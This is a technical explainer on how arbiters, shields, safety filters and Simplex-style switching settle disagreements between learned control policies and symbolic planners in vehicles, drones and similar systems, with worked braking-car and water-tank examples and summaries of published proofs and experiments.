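# Arbitrating between a learned policy and a symbolic planner when they disagree

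## How a learned policy and a symbolic planner come to share control

Self-driving cars, drones and robots repeatedly observe their surroundings and choose what to do next. Engineers have two broad ways to build the component that makes this choice. A *learned policy* is a controller, usually a neural network, trained to map observations to actions. A *symbolic planner* derives actions, or a list of permitted actions, from an explicit model and explicit rules; here the term also covers simpler rule-based controllers. Many systems contain both, and at times the two propose different actions. An *arbiter* then selects which action the machine executes. Control theory, computer science and aerospace engineering each developed versions of the arbiter, so it is also called a shield, safety filter, runtime assurance mechanism or Simplex decision module.

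The arrangement has reached production cars. In the company statement *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes the Mercedes-Benz CLA's software as a learned end-to-end driving system with a classical safety stack running in parallel. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists a "policy and safety evaluator" as part of NVIDIA's driving software.

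### Why designers pair them

Neural networks can approximate functions that nobody understands well enough to write down, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) rates their performance above that of any other method. But it is hard to prove anything about them. Verifying a network means proving that it satisfies a stated property for every input in a given range, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still calls this an open problem. One kind of task in the annual competition is to determine whether any alteration below a set size can change a network's label for a single image. It is a much larger problem to determine whether a car steered by a network can ever hit something, because each output of the network changes its next input.

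Proofs of that larger kind exist for some cases. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, cite work on emergency braking that covers a learned controller together with a model of the vehicle. For large foundation models, they recommend limiting the network's power to act instead of trying to prove the whole network correct. The network supplies the capability but controls the vehicle only while a runtime monitor finds that the safety conditions are met. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give a practical reason for this approach. Their arbiter uses only the vehicle's state and the proposed action, so engineers need not repeat the arbiter's proof each time they retrain the policy.

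A learned policy is needed only if it drives better than a planner. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) compares the two by freezing the perception of UniAD, a learned driving model, and replacing its planner with each of sixteen textbook planners. In one simulated scene, a car stands still 20 m ahead. UniAD's own planner keeps driving and hits it after four seconds, while the best textbook planner passes it on the left. Over 80 scenes with a standing car, UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 and the best textbook planner in 13. All sixteen textbook planners collided less often per driven step than UniAD's, but fourteen of them drove more slowly and got less far along the route. Against cars that steered at the vehicle, the best textbook planner had no advantage. The comparison also includes only one learned planner, and another learned model, WA-JEPA,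 scored higher than all sixteen textbook planners on the same scenarios.

A planner can also fail because its model is too crude for the scene. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) ran a rule-based and a mostly learned driving planner under one arbiter. Each planner led in about half of the 14 scenario types of a standard benchmark. On a harder set of scenes, the rule-based planner scored 9 out of 100 at overtaking parked vehicles, against 27 for the learned one, but led by 61 to 41 in medium traffic. These numbers are rough because there were only ten scenes of each type. At least one planner's proposal failed the arbiter's collision check in 0.70% of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12%, so when one failed, the other usually passed.

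That is a good argument for pairing, though it concerns performance more than safety. At-fault collisions fell from 25 for each original planner to 16 for the pair. When Le Large and colleagues put the same check, with its harder emergency brake, around each planner alone, they counted 17 and 15. The check reduced collisions, and the second planner raised the driving score. Computing time can also matter. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026) pairs a fast learned policy with a slower solver and reports little benefit where the fallback already runs quickly.

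### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, can brake at up to 5 m/s², and makes one decision per second. Its *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, here its speed and its distance from the obstacle. Its *action* is the braking rate it applies for the coming second. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, such as a small positive number for progress or a large negative one for a crash. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy improves by trial and error. A training program lets it act, records the rewards, and adjusts it to increase the expected total reward.

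The usual mathematical model is the *Markov decision process*, which Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write as a tuple (S, A, T, r, γ) in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and T gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The reward is r, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. "Markov" means that the past matters only through the current state. In an example from Koenighofer and colleagues, a drone flying north from one grid cell reaches the next free cell with probability p, and the wind pushes it into a building with probability 1 − p.

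The arbiter needs its own definition of safety because reward alone does not make a policy safe. During training, the policy has to try actions before their consequences are known, and after training it has only learned to associate crashes with low reward.

### Safe now, and safe from now on

A definition of safety that only requires the car not to have hit anything is too weak. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet broken any rule but can no longer avoid breaking one.

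Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sets of states in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. The *constraint set* contains every state that breaks no rule at this moment. An *invariant safe set* is a subset of the constraint set, and from each state in that subset, some choice of actions keeps the system inside it forever. If the model includes disturbances such as wind, this must hold for every disturbance in the model.

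For the braking car at distance *d* and speed *v*, the constraint set is *d* ≥ 0. Braking at 5 m/s² from speed *v* takes *v*²/(2 × 5) metres, so the largest invariant safe set is *d* ≥ *v*²/10. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 m to stop, so at a distance of 30 m it is in the constraint set but outside the safe set.

An action is acceptable if the state it leads to is still in the safe set. Holding speed for one more second takes the car 20 m closer to the obstacle, and it then needs another 40 m to stop, so the arbiter permits this only if the obstacle is at least 60 m away. At 50 m the car is still in the safe set, but holding speed for another second is unsafe because the car would then hit the obstacle at 10 m/s even if it braked fully.

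### Four ways to settle a disagreement at 50 m

Suppose that at 50 m the planner proposes full braking but the policy proposes holding speed, perhaps because such obstacles usually moved away in training.

Under a **veto**, the arbiter tests the policy's proposed action and, because it leads out of the safe set, substitutes another for this one second. The substitute may be the planner's full braking or the permitted action closest to the proposal, a variant called *projection*. Here, projection gives the gentlest braking that keeps the car in the safe set, about 2.35 m/s². One second later, the car has 31.2 m left and needs all of it to stop, so it has to brake fully from then on.

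**Intersection** applies the arbiter before the policy chooses. The policy receives the permitted range, from 2.35 to 5 m/s², and picks within it. A policy trained for smooth rides might choose 3 m/s² and keep 2.6 m in reserve. Krasowski and colleagues call this action masking. Koenighofer and colleagues call it pre-shielding, and call a veto post-shielding. With intersection, the policy makes the final choice among safe actions, but its learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. A veto can be applied to the output of almost any policy.

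With **switching**, the arbiter gives a backup controller control of the car until some release condition holds. If that condition is a full stop, the car halts 10 m short of the obstacle. Now suppose the arbiter instead uses a veto that substitutes full braking, and the policy proposes to hold speed every second. The arbiter brakes for two seconds, which leaves the car at 10 m/s with 20 m to go. Holding speed is now barely permissible, so the arbiter has to allow it. It then brakes again, and the car stops with its bumper touching the obstacle. Both outcomes satisfy the rule, so a designer who wants to avoid the second has to add a margin.

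Switching between controllers requires a safe handover. *Physical AI* (2026) calls for a region from which the backup can demonstrably recover, enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays, and rules for returning control without constant toggling. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that handover logic introduces new failure modes, which research on safety algorithms tends to neglect. Ride quality can suffer too. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), where a checking module can switch from a neural planner to a model-based one, the safer trajectories are less like a human driver's.

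In all of these interventions, a proposal either passes or does not, and *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) finds the same logic in most existing safety filters. Under **confidence weighting**, the arbiter instead mixes the two proposals, or picks one, according to how much it trusts each at that moment. With weight *w* on the policy, the car brakes at 5(1 − *w*) m/s². Equal weights give 2.5 m/s², which is enough to avoid a collision. A weight of 0.8 gives 1 m/s², and the car then collides at about 7.5 m/s even if it brakes fully from the next second onwards. The mixture is safe at 50 m only while *w* stays below roughly 0.53. That limit depends on the braking distance, not on confidence in the policy.

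Real arbiters combine these schemes. The one in *Mosaic* vetoes proposals that fail its collision check, picks the best-scoring of the rest, and falls back on an emergency stop if none remain.

### What "guaranteed safe" can mean

The most demanding claim is that no rule violation can occur in any case the model allows. To establish it, Koenighofer and colleagues remove the probabilities from the Markov decision process and treat the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst available move. An action passes only if the machine can stay safe against every future move by that opponent. Krasowski and colleagues allow the test to reject safe actions, but never to accept unsafe ones.

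Often no action passes such a test. A drone, for example, cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically enough. The designer can instead permit an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps can still be kept below a threshold. The fixed horizon is necessary because even a very rare event will almost surely happen given unlimited time. In one simulation by Koenighofer and colleagues, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing a drone at each move, and the horizon was 20 steps. With the threshold at zero, the drone took a long detour around a building. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, it could fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than a drone without an arbiter.

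An observed failure rate gives weaker assurance because it covers only the tests or miles counted so far, and it supports a claim about the future only through statistical assumptions. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs enough failure-free miles to bring that probability below 5%. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies this to a target of 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ failures per mile, half its human baseline, and with a safety factor of 2 arrives at about 844 million failure-free miles. Commercial aviation has a stricter threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, which Hobbs and colleagues cite as one in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, a fleet would have to fly some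 three billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate that rate, even with no safety factor.

Proofs can establish both the worst-case and the probabilistic guarantee, even for situations nobody has tested, but they hold only for the model. If a wet road limits the car's braking to 4 m/s², it now needs 50 m to stop. An arbiter built for 5 m/s² still lets the car hold its speed at 60 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s even though the proof is correct. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a model that covers everything the real system can do, including uncertainty. Perception is another gap. An arbiter can keep the car out of every state marked "collision", but as Koenighofer and colleagues point out, it cannot ensure that a vision system classified the object correctly.

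Researchers can test how an arbiter affects learning by training the same policy with and without one and changing nothing else. Koenighofer and colleagues did this with a drone that had to avoid a second, hostile one. Over five runs, the policy without an arbiter crashed many times before it learned to avoid collisions. The policy with an arbiter never crashed, and it learned the delivery task in far less time. The same method can show *dependence*, where a policy is safe only while the arbiter it trained with stays in place. The results strictly apply only to the simulator, task and learning algorithm used. The same limit applies to thresholds tuned in such tests, and Zheng and colleagues state that this kind of calibration gives no formal guarantee.

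Field records reflect problems that models and simulators leave out, such as worn brakes and misread sensors. But they describe the whole system, so you can't tell from a low crash rate whether the policy drove well or the arbiter kept preventing its crashes, unless the operator also logs the interventions. The mileage formula also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for software that keeps changing. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that an update or a new environment may break this assumption. If an update does, the miles driven before it are weak evidence of how the car will perform afterwards.

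## Proofs about vetoing or restricting actions

An arbiter that vetoes or restricts actions has to know which actions are safe in each state. If the model of the environment is small enough, a program can compute this for every state in advance, and the result is called a *shield*. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to build a shield for a policy that is still learning. They proved that a policy acting under the shield never breaks the safety rule, and that the shield never blocks an action it could safely have allowed. Both proofs apply only to environments that match the shield's model.

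### The rule and the abstraction

The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve, which lets in 1 to 2 litres per second when open and nothing when closed. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, so a learned policy can save energy by finding out which levels use less. Separately, the safety rule requires that the tank never run dry or overflow, and that each new valve setting last at least three seconds to limit wear.

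*Linear temporal logic* is a notation for rules about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", here one second later. The tank's rule is:

```
G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

The second line requires a valve that is open now and closed one second later to stay closed for the two seconds after that. The third line sets the same requirement for a valve that opens.

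This is a safety rule in the technical sense because every violation happens at a definite moment. No finite stretch of operation can disprove "The tank is eventually full", so that is not a safety rule. A standard algorithm translates a safety rule into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the water level and valve setting each second and enters an error state at the first violation. The tank's automaton tracks how long the valve has held its setting, and its safe range is 1 to 99 litres.

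The shield also needs an *abstraction*, a simplified model of what the environment can do. For the tank, this is a pair of flow limits: the level changes by 0 to +2 litres per second with the valve open, and by −1 to 0 with it closed. The abstraction leaves out the heater because it doesn't affect safety. An abstraction must include all behaviour that occurs in reality, though it may also include behaviour that never does.

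A shield can work from much coarser information than the policy does. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The policy received the car's position and heading, while the shield received only which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shield took two seconds to compute. The car never crashed with the shield, while a car trained without it was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game *Seaquest*, the policy received only the screen image, but the shield took the submarine's depth and oxygen from the simulator's internal state, whereas a real submarine would have to measure them.

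### A game against the environment

The program combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between the controller and an opponent that represents the environment. A game state *g* pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction. At each step the opponent picks an observation *l*, the controller picks an action *a*, and the game moves to a new state δ(*g*, *l*, *a*). The controller wins if the play never reaches the error state. The tank's game has 602 states.

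The *winning region* W contains every game state from which the controller can keep winning forever, whatever the opponent does. It is the largest invariant safe set of this finite model. Koenighofer and colleagues describe how to compute it backwards. The program first marks the error state as dangerous. It then marks each state in which, for every action, the opponent has a reply that leads to a marked state, and repeats this until there are no more states to mark. The unmarked states form W. Computing time is proportional to the size of the game, but each feature added to the model multiplies the number of states.

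In the tank, a valve that has been open for two seconds must stay open for a third. At 98 litres, that third second can raise the level to 100, so the program marks this state. It then marks 96 litres with the valve open for one second, because full inflow would raise the level to 98 a second later. It leaves 94 litres with a long-closed valve unmarked, because the valve can stay closed. But opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to the marked state at 96 litres one second later, so the shield blocks that action.

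The same limits follow from the worst case. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which the level can rise by up to 2 litres per second, or 6 litres in total. From 93 litres the level can reach at most 99, so 93 is the highest level at which the valve may open. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which the level can fall by up to 1 litre per second. Starting from 4 litres, at least 1 litre remains, but starting from 3, the tank could run empty.

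An open valve may therefore close only when the tank holds at least 4 litres. Once a setting has lasted three seconds, the controller can decide again every second, and a closed valve may stay closed until the level falls below 2 litres. The shield then opens it and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

| Valve setting, held for 3 s or more | Choice | Worst case | Permitted at |
|---|---|---|---|
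| closed | open | +6 litres in 3 s | 93 litres or less |
| closed | stay closed | −1 litre in 1 s | 2 litres or more |
| open | close | −3 litres in 3 s | 4 litres or more |
| open | stay open | +2 litres in 1 s | 97 litres or less |

### From the winning region to a shield

With W in hand, the shield is a lookup. The restricting form, which implements intersection, returns every action that keeps the game in the winning region:

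```
permitted(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }
```

The correcting form, which implements a veto, takes the policy's proposal *a* and returns a single action:

```
executed(g, l, a) = a    if δ(g, l, a) ∈ W
                    a′   otherwise
```

Here a′ is an arbitrary action for which δ(*g*, *l*, a′) is in W, fixed in advance for each situation. At 95 litres, with the valve closed for a long time, the restricting form returns only "stay closed", and the correcting form replaces "open" with "stay closed".

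With more than two actions, the restricting form leaves the policy a choice. Many policies assign a probability to each action and then draw one. Krasowski and colleagues describe the usual way to restrict such a policy to permitted actions, which is to set the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and divide the others by their sum. If a drone's policy assigns 0.5 to north, 0.3 to east and 0.2 to west, and the shield forbids north, the drone flies east with probability 0.6 and west with probability 0.4.

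### The two proofs

The proof of correctness is by induction over time. The game starts in W, since otherwise no shield would exist for this rule and abstraction. Suppose the game is in W at some step. By the definition of W, for every observation the opponent can choose, the controller has at least one action that keeps the game in W. The shield allows only such actions, so the game is still in W at the next step. Since the error state is outside W, the system never reaches it. The proof does not depend on the policy, so it holds for an untrained policy that acts at random as well as for a fully trained one.

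Minimal interference is harder to prove, because the shield may block an action that would have turned out fine. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the abstraction and the observations so far could not have ruled out a violation. Suppose the shield blocks an action after some history of observations. Then the opponent can force a violation from there, using only moves that the abstraction allows. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment that fits the abstraction and the same observations, and in which every move that the abstraction allows has a positive probability. A safety violation takes finitely many steps, so it has a positive probability in this environment once the policy takes the action, whatever the policy does afterwards. A shield that allowed the action would therefore fail to guarantee safety in an environment consistent with the abstraction and the observations.

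This result is weaker than its name suggests, because the shield blocks as little as possible only for the given abstraction. For example, if the tank's real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, the valve could safely open at 94 litres, since the level would reach at most 98.5 litres after three seconds. The shield still forbids opening it. The proof is also only about when the shield intervenes, and it does not limit how much the substitute a′ differs from the proposal or how much reward the substitution loses.

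### When no action is left

The definition of W guarantees at least one permitted action everywhere in the winning region. In the table, a valve free to change has at least one permitted choice at every level from 1 to 99 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues explicitly make having a permitted action part of correctness. This requirement matters because a shield that blocks every action also prevents every forbidden one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) warn that a shield whose rule only lists states to avoid may create such a deadlock.

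If a designer intersects the action lists of two components, the result can be empty. A policy may output a short ranking of its preferred actions, all of which may be unsafe. In that case, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues picks a safe action that is not on the list.

Two safety components can also contradict each other. Suppose one enforces only the water limits and the other only the three-second rule. At 97 litres both permit opening the valve, the first because the level will be at most 99 after one second and the valve can then close again. If the level has reached 99 litres one second later, the first component permits only closing the valve and the second permits only keeping it open, so no action is allowed by both. Solving one game for both rules avoids this, because the combined shield already forbids opening the valve at 97 litres.

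### Choosing a substitute

Any substitute action that keeps the game in W preserves the proof, so a designer can choose among them by other criteria. A fixed action such as braking is the simplest choice and needs almost no computation, but it ignores the action the policy proposed. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, also let the user pick the least risky action or the safe action that the policy rates highest.

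The last option stays closest to the policy's purpose. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a version of it, but only on one small grid, where a robot had to visit two regions while an opponent circled in the middle. The robot's policy submitted either one action or a ranking of three, and the shield executed the first safe one. The robot found the best path only when its policy ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked proposals.

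Steering angles and braking forces vary continuously, so the arbiter can instead replace a proposed action with the nearest safe one. A common tool is the *control barrier function*, a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. Let α be an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If *h* never decreases faster than α(*h*), its maximum rate of decrease shrinks to zero as *h* approaches zero, so *h* cannot become negative. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) gives conditions of this kind under which the system stays in the safe set.

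In most applications the control input *u* enters the equations of motion linearly, as in ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (2023) writes the set of safe inputs for such a system as:

```
U_s = { u ∈ U : L_f h + L_g h · u ≥ −α(h) }
```

U is the set of inputs the hardware can deliver. The left-hand side of the inequality is the rate at which *h* changes. L_f h is the part of that rate that occurs without any input, and L_g h · u is the part due to the input. The arbiter then looks for the input in U_s with the smallest squared distance from the policy's proposal. This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes the result as the smallest change to the desired input that keeps the system safe.

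For the car that can brake at up to 5 m/s², the safe set was *d* ≥ *v*²/10, so let *h* = *d* − *v*²/10. If the car brakes at rate *b*, *h* changes at the rate −*v* + *vb*/5. With α(*h*) = *kh*, the condition becomes:

```
b ≥ 5 · (1 − k·h/v)
```

At 50 m and 20 m/s, *h* is 10. For *k* = 1 per second, the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and the required braking rises towards 5 as *h* approaches zero. For *k* = 2, it doesn't have to brake yet. This is still safe if the arbiter adjusts the brakes continuously, because it will start braking a moment later. But if it decides only once per second, the car can no longer stop in time by the next decision. The theorem assumes continuous time, so a digital controller must allow for the gaps between its decisions.

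An optimistic barrier function can leave the program with no solution. If a designer assumes brakes of 10 m/s² and sets *h* = *d* − *v*²/20, the condition at the edge of the supposed safe set is *b* ≥ 10. The real brakes cannot deliver that, so the permitted set is again empty. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) proves that the corrected input varies continuously with the state, but only if the permitted set is non-empty everywhere. With disturbances such as wind, the conditions in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) guarantee only that the system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. The car could therefore stop slightly past the line, so the designer should place the line short of the real limit.

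Krasowski and colleagues point out that a valid *h* is hard to find, especially among moving obstacles. They also compared the schemes experimentally on an inverted pendulum and a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds each. All the arbiters kept the system safe. In the drone task, the main comparison, replacing an unsafe action with a *random* safe one earned more reward on average than either projection or masking, and intervened less often. Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection without a solution, so it needed its own fallback. Projection also tends to place the system at the edge of what is safe, where few safe actions remain for the next step. They advise against projection unless a barrier function or a similar formulation already exists. Driving in traffic is a much harder task than balancing a drone, however, and the schemes could rank differently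 there.

### When the abstraction is wrong

The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. The game's definition counts a state as safe for the controller if the rule has not been broken *or* if the environment has already done something the abstraction excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all states of the second kind into one "paradise state", in which the controller has permanently won.

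Without this clause, the opponent could win by letting 50 litres flow in within a second, and the program would classify every action as unsafe. But the clause also means that the proof doesn't cover anything that happens after the abstraction has failed. If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres per second, the shield still permits opening it at 93 litres, which can bring the level to 102 and overflow the tank without contradicting the theorem.

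The shield's later behaviour is worse, because it stops restricting the machine once the machine is in a situation that nobody modelled. Every action in the paradise state leads back to that state, which belongs to W, so the formula for permitted actions allows all of them. A designer should treat entry into this state as an alarm and connect it to a fallback. For any state outside the winning region, Koenighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback such as braking, landing or taking the safest action available.

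According to Krasowski and colleagues' summary, Fulton and Platzer's method runs a second monitor that checks whether recent transitions fit the model. The method can also start from several candidate models, and the proof then requires at least one of them to be correct at all times.

Such monitors catch only errors that show up in the readings. If the tank's gauge reads 5 litres too low, the shield may open the valve at a reading of 93 when the tank holds 98. Three seconds of full inflow would take the tank to 104 litres, so it would overflow. The monitor would miss this because the reading would never exceed 99 and every reading would fit the abstraction.

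### Shields that accept some risk

Where no action is entirely safe, a probabilistic shield permits those whose risk stays below a threshold δ. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action *a* in state *s*, for a horizon of *n* steps, as follows:

```
risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′, n − 1)

permitted(s) = { a : risk(s, a) ≤ δ }
```

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The function r gives the lowest probability of a violation within the remaining steps that any policy could achieve from s′. The calculation assumes that the system will behave as safely as possible after this one action, which a policy that maximises reward does not necessarily do.

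A threshold of 5% limits each decision on its own, so small risks can add up over a mission. Koenighofer and colleagues show this in a small model where the chance of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 0.1. A policy meets this limit if it takes the risky action B at most once. But the shield permits B at every step, because taking it now is acceptable if safe actions follow, so a policy can take B every time and exceed the limit. The shield could keep track of risks already taken, but such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute. Forbidding B altogether works in this model, but as a general approach it leads to states where the shield blocks every action even though safe policies exist.

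The proof that a permitted action always exists also fails. When the shield permits a risky action, the bad outcome sometimes happens, and the system can reach a state where every action's risk exceeds the threshold. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then permits only the least risky actions.

In one test, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping on each slippery tile. With a shield set to a threshold of 1% or 0.1%, the agent kept its distance from the lava and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. These results are averages over five runs on a small grid. The program has to list every state of the model, which rules out large environments for now.

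### Shields that cannot see the whole state

The constructions so far assume that the arbiter receives the exact state. Suppose the tank's gauge can be wrong by up to 1 litre in either direction. At a reading of 93, the true level could be anywhere from 92 to 94, and opening the valve is unsafe at 94. A shield that relies on the latest reading must therefore forbid opening at readings above 92 and closing at readings below 5.

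Carr and colleagues generalise this. Their shield keeps a list, called the *belief support*, of all states the system could be in, given the actions and observations so far. The shield permits an action only if, whatever observation comes next, the system can still be kept safe whichever state on the new list it is in. They show that this requires no probabilities, because two situations with the same list are either both safe or both unsafe, however likely each state on the list is.

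Their theorems also specify which modelling errors are harmless. If the rule only lists states to avoid, the model may contain transitions that never occur in reality, but it must not omit any that do. If the rule also requires the system to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because otherwise the system could follow a route to the goal that exists only in the model and end up in a dead end. Even with an exact model, the shield only keeps the goal reachable. To prove that the policy reaches it, Carr and colleagues assume that the policy continues to try every permitted action in any state it keeps returning to, and the proof sets no limit on how long this takes.

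In six simulated tasks, a policy trained without a shield broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while a policy trained with the shield never broke it. Giving the policy the list of possible states without a shield did not make it safe, because the list summarises the past and does not show where an action may lead. The shield did little to help the policy find the goal in Evade, a task in which an agent must slip past a faster robot. Choosing at random among permitted actions succeeded in only 8% of episodes, compared with about 1% without the shield.

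### Shields that learn their model

A probabilistic shield requires transition probabilities, which are often unknown before training begins. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. While the policy trains, their program counts how often each transition occurs and derives a range for its probability. Every 1,000 episodes, it computes a new shield from the updated ranges.

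The designer must decide how the shield should treat these ranges. Suppose the data so far put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the threshold is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the worst case, 30%, and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* one allows it. A robust shield can keep blocking safe actions that the policy has rarely tried, because the policy can't collect the data that would show them to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the policy take a completely random action 5% of the time during training, without the shield's protection.

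The experiments covered five simulated environments, with every run repeated 100 times. The clearest success was a task in which an agent collects rewards near a gravity well. Policies trained without a shield ended up unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, compared with about 4% for policies with the default adaptive shield. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the final policies with the adaptive shield were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The other aircraft changes altitude at random, so the program needed more data than it had, and the shield mostly fell back on the least risky actions it could find.

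The shield's horizon, or how many steps ahead it looked, mattered as much as the probabilities. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows it for 100 steps. Shields with horizons of up to 75 steps let the policy take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes ended unsafely, the same rate as with no shield. With a horizon of 100 steps, the rate fell to zero and the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In the gravity task, extending the horizon from 100 to 200 steps lowered the share of unsafe episodes from 4.0% to 1.5%, but it also lowered the average reward from 8.27 to 1.24.

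### Training the policy and the shield in turn

With continuous states, a designer can rarely compute the exact winning region and has to use a smaller set that a verifier can handle. A poorly chosen set may limit the policy throughout training. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) let the safe set change as the policy improves.

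Their controller has three parts: a neural network *f*, a simple symbolic controller *g*, and a set of states φ that proves *g* safe. The set φ contains all starting states and no unsafe ones, and under *g* the system can never leave it, even in the worst case the model allows. The combined controller is a veto:

```
action(s) = f(s)   if every state that can follow f(s) lies in φ
            g(s)   otherwise
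```

Training starts from a hand-made *g* and repeats three steps:

1. *Lift.* Train a network *f* to imitate *g*, so that learning starts from a controller known to be safe.
2. *Update.* Improve *f* by reinforcement learning. The controller *g* and the set φ do not change in this step, so the combination remains safe however badly *f* behaves.
3. *Project.* Search for a new symbolic controller that imitates the combination as closely as possible and that a verifier can prove safe. It replaces *g*, and the set from its proof replaces φ.

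The verifier never has to analyse the network. When Anderson and colleagues tried to verify their networks directly, the best available tools could not finish any of them within half an hour. The symbolic controllers are much easier to check because they are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the states into regions and apply one linear formula in each.

Two standard learning methods, one of them designed for safe learning, each broke the safety rule during training in eight of ten control tasks. Anderson and colleagues' method, which updates its shield, rules out these violations as long as its model is correct. It also outperformed a version with a fixed shield in four of the ten tasks, two of them by a wide margin. In a cruise-control task, the policy with the fixed shield was the first to slow down behind the car in front. The policy with the updated shield closed the gap faster,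 braked later and still avoided a crash. The two standard methods braked too late and hit the car.

Verification took most of the computing time. In eight of the tasks, finding new symbolic controllers took 87% of the training time on average. In the slowest task, the search took about 7.7 hours, compared with 72 minutes for training the network.

Anderson and colleagues also bound how far the average cost of the symbolic controllers lies above the best achievable after *T* rounds. The excess is at most of the order

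```
σ · √(1/T + ε) + β + L · ζ
```

where σ measures the noise in the learning signal, ε the error of the projection step, β the sampling bias, L the smoothness of the cost function and ζ the probability that *g* has to step in. More training shrinks only the 1/T term. The last term grows with the number of interventions, because when *g* acts, the learner finds out nothing about what *f* would have achieved. This bound assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which real control tasks need not satisfy.

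The safety proof needs a correct worst-case model but does not need that assumption. Anderson and colleagues built the model by hand for each task, replacing curved functions with straight upper and lower bounds, and kept it fixed throughout training. They call this a limitation because the method updates the policy and the shield but cannot correct the model.

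## Proofs about switching to a backup controller

To compute a winning region, a program has to consider every strategy the controller could follow. The calculation is easier if the arbiter always responds to danger by handing control to a fixed backup controller, because the designer then needs to know only the states from which that backup keeps the system safe.

Lui Sha described this arrangement, the *Simplex architecture*, in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It pairs an unverified advanced controller, such as a learned policy, with a simple, verified backup, and a decision module, the arbiter, switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes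 it more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

### A fast sorter with a slow one behind it

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* shows that the idea also works outside control engineering, using sorting as an example. Bubble Sort is slow but simple enough to prove correct. Suppose another program sorts much faster but is too complex to verify. Sha runs the two in separate virtual machines. The fast program can change the list only through a small verified component, which lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. The component then checks whether the list is in order, which takes far less time than sorting it. If the check fails or the fast program exceeds its time limit, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead.

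Both restrictions are necessary. If the fast program could alter items, it could return the list 1, 2, 3 every time and pass the check. With both in place, the output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a person did the sorting. In the worst case, sorting takes the time limit plus the time Bubble Sort needs.

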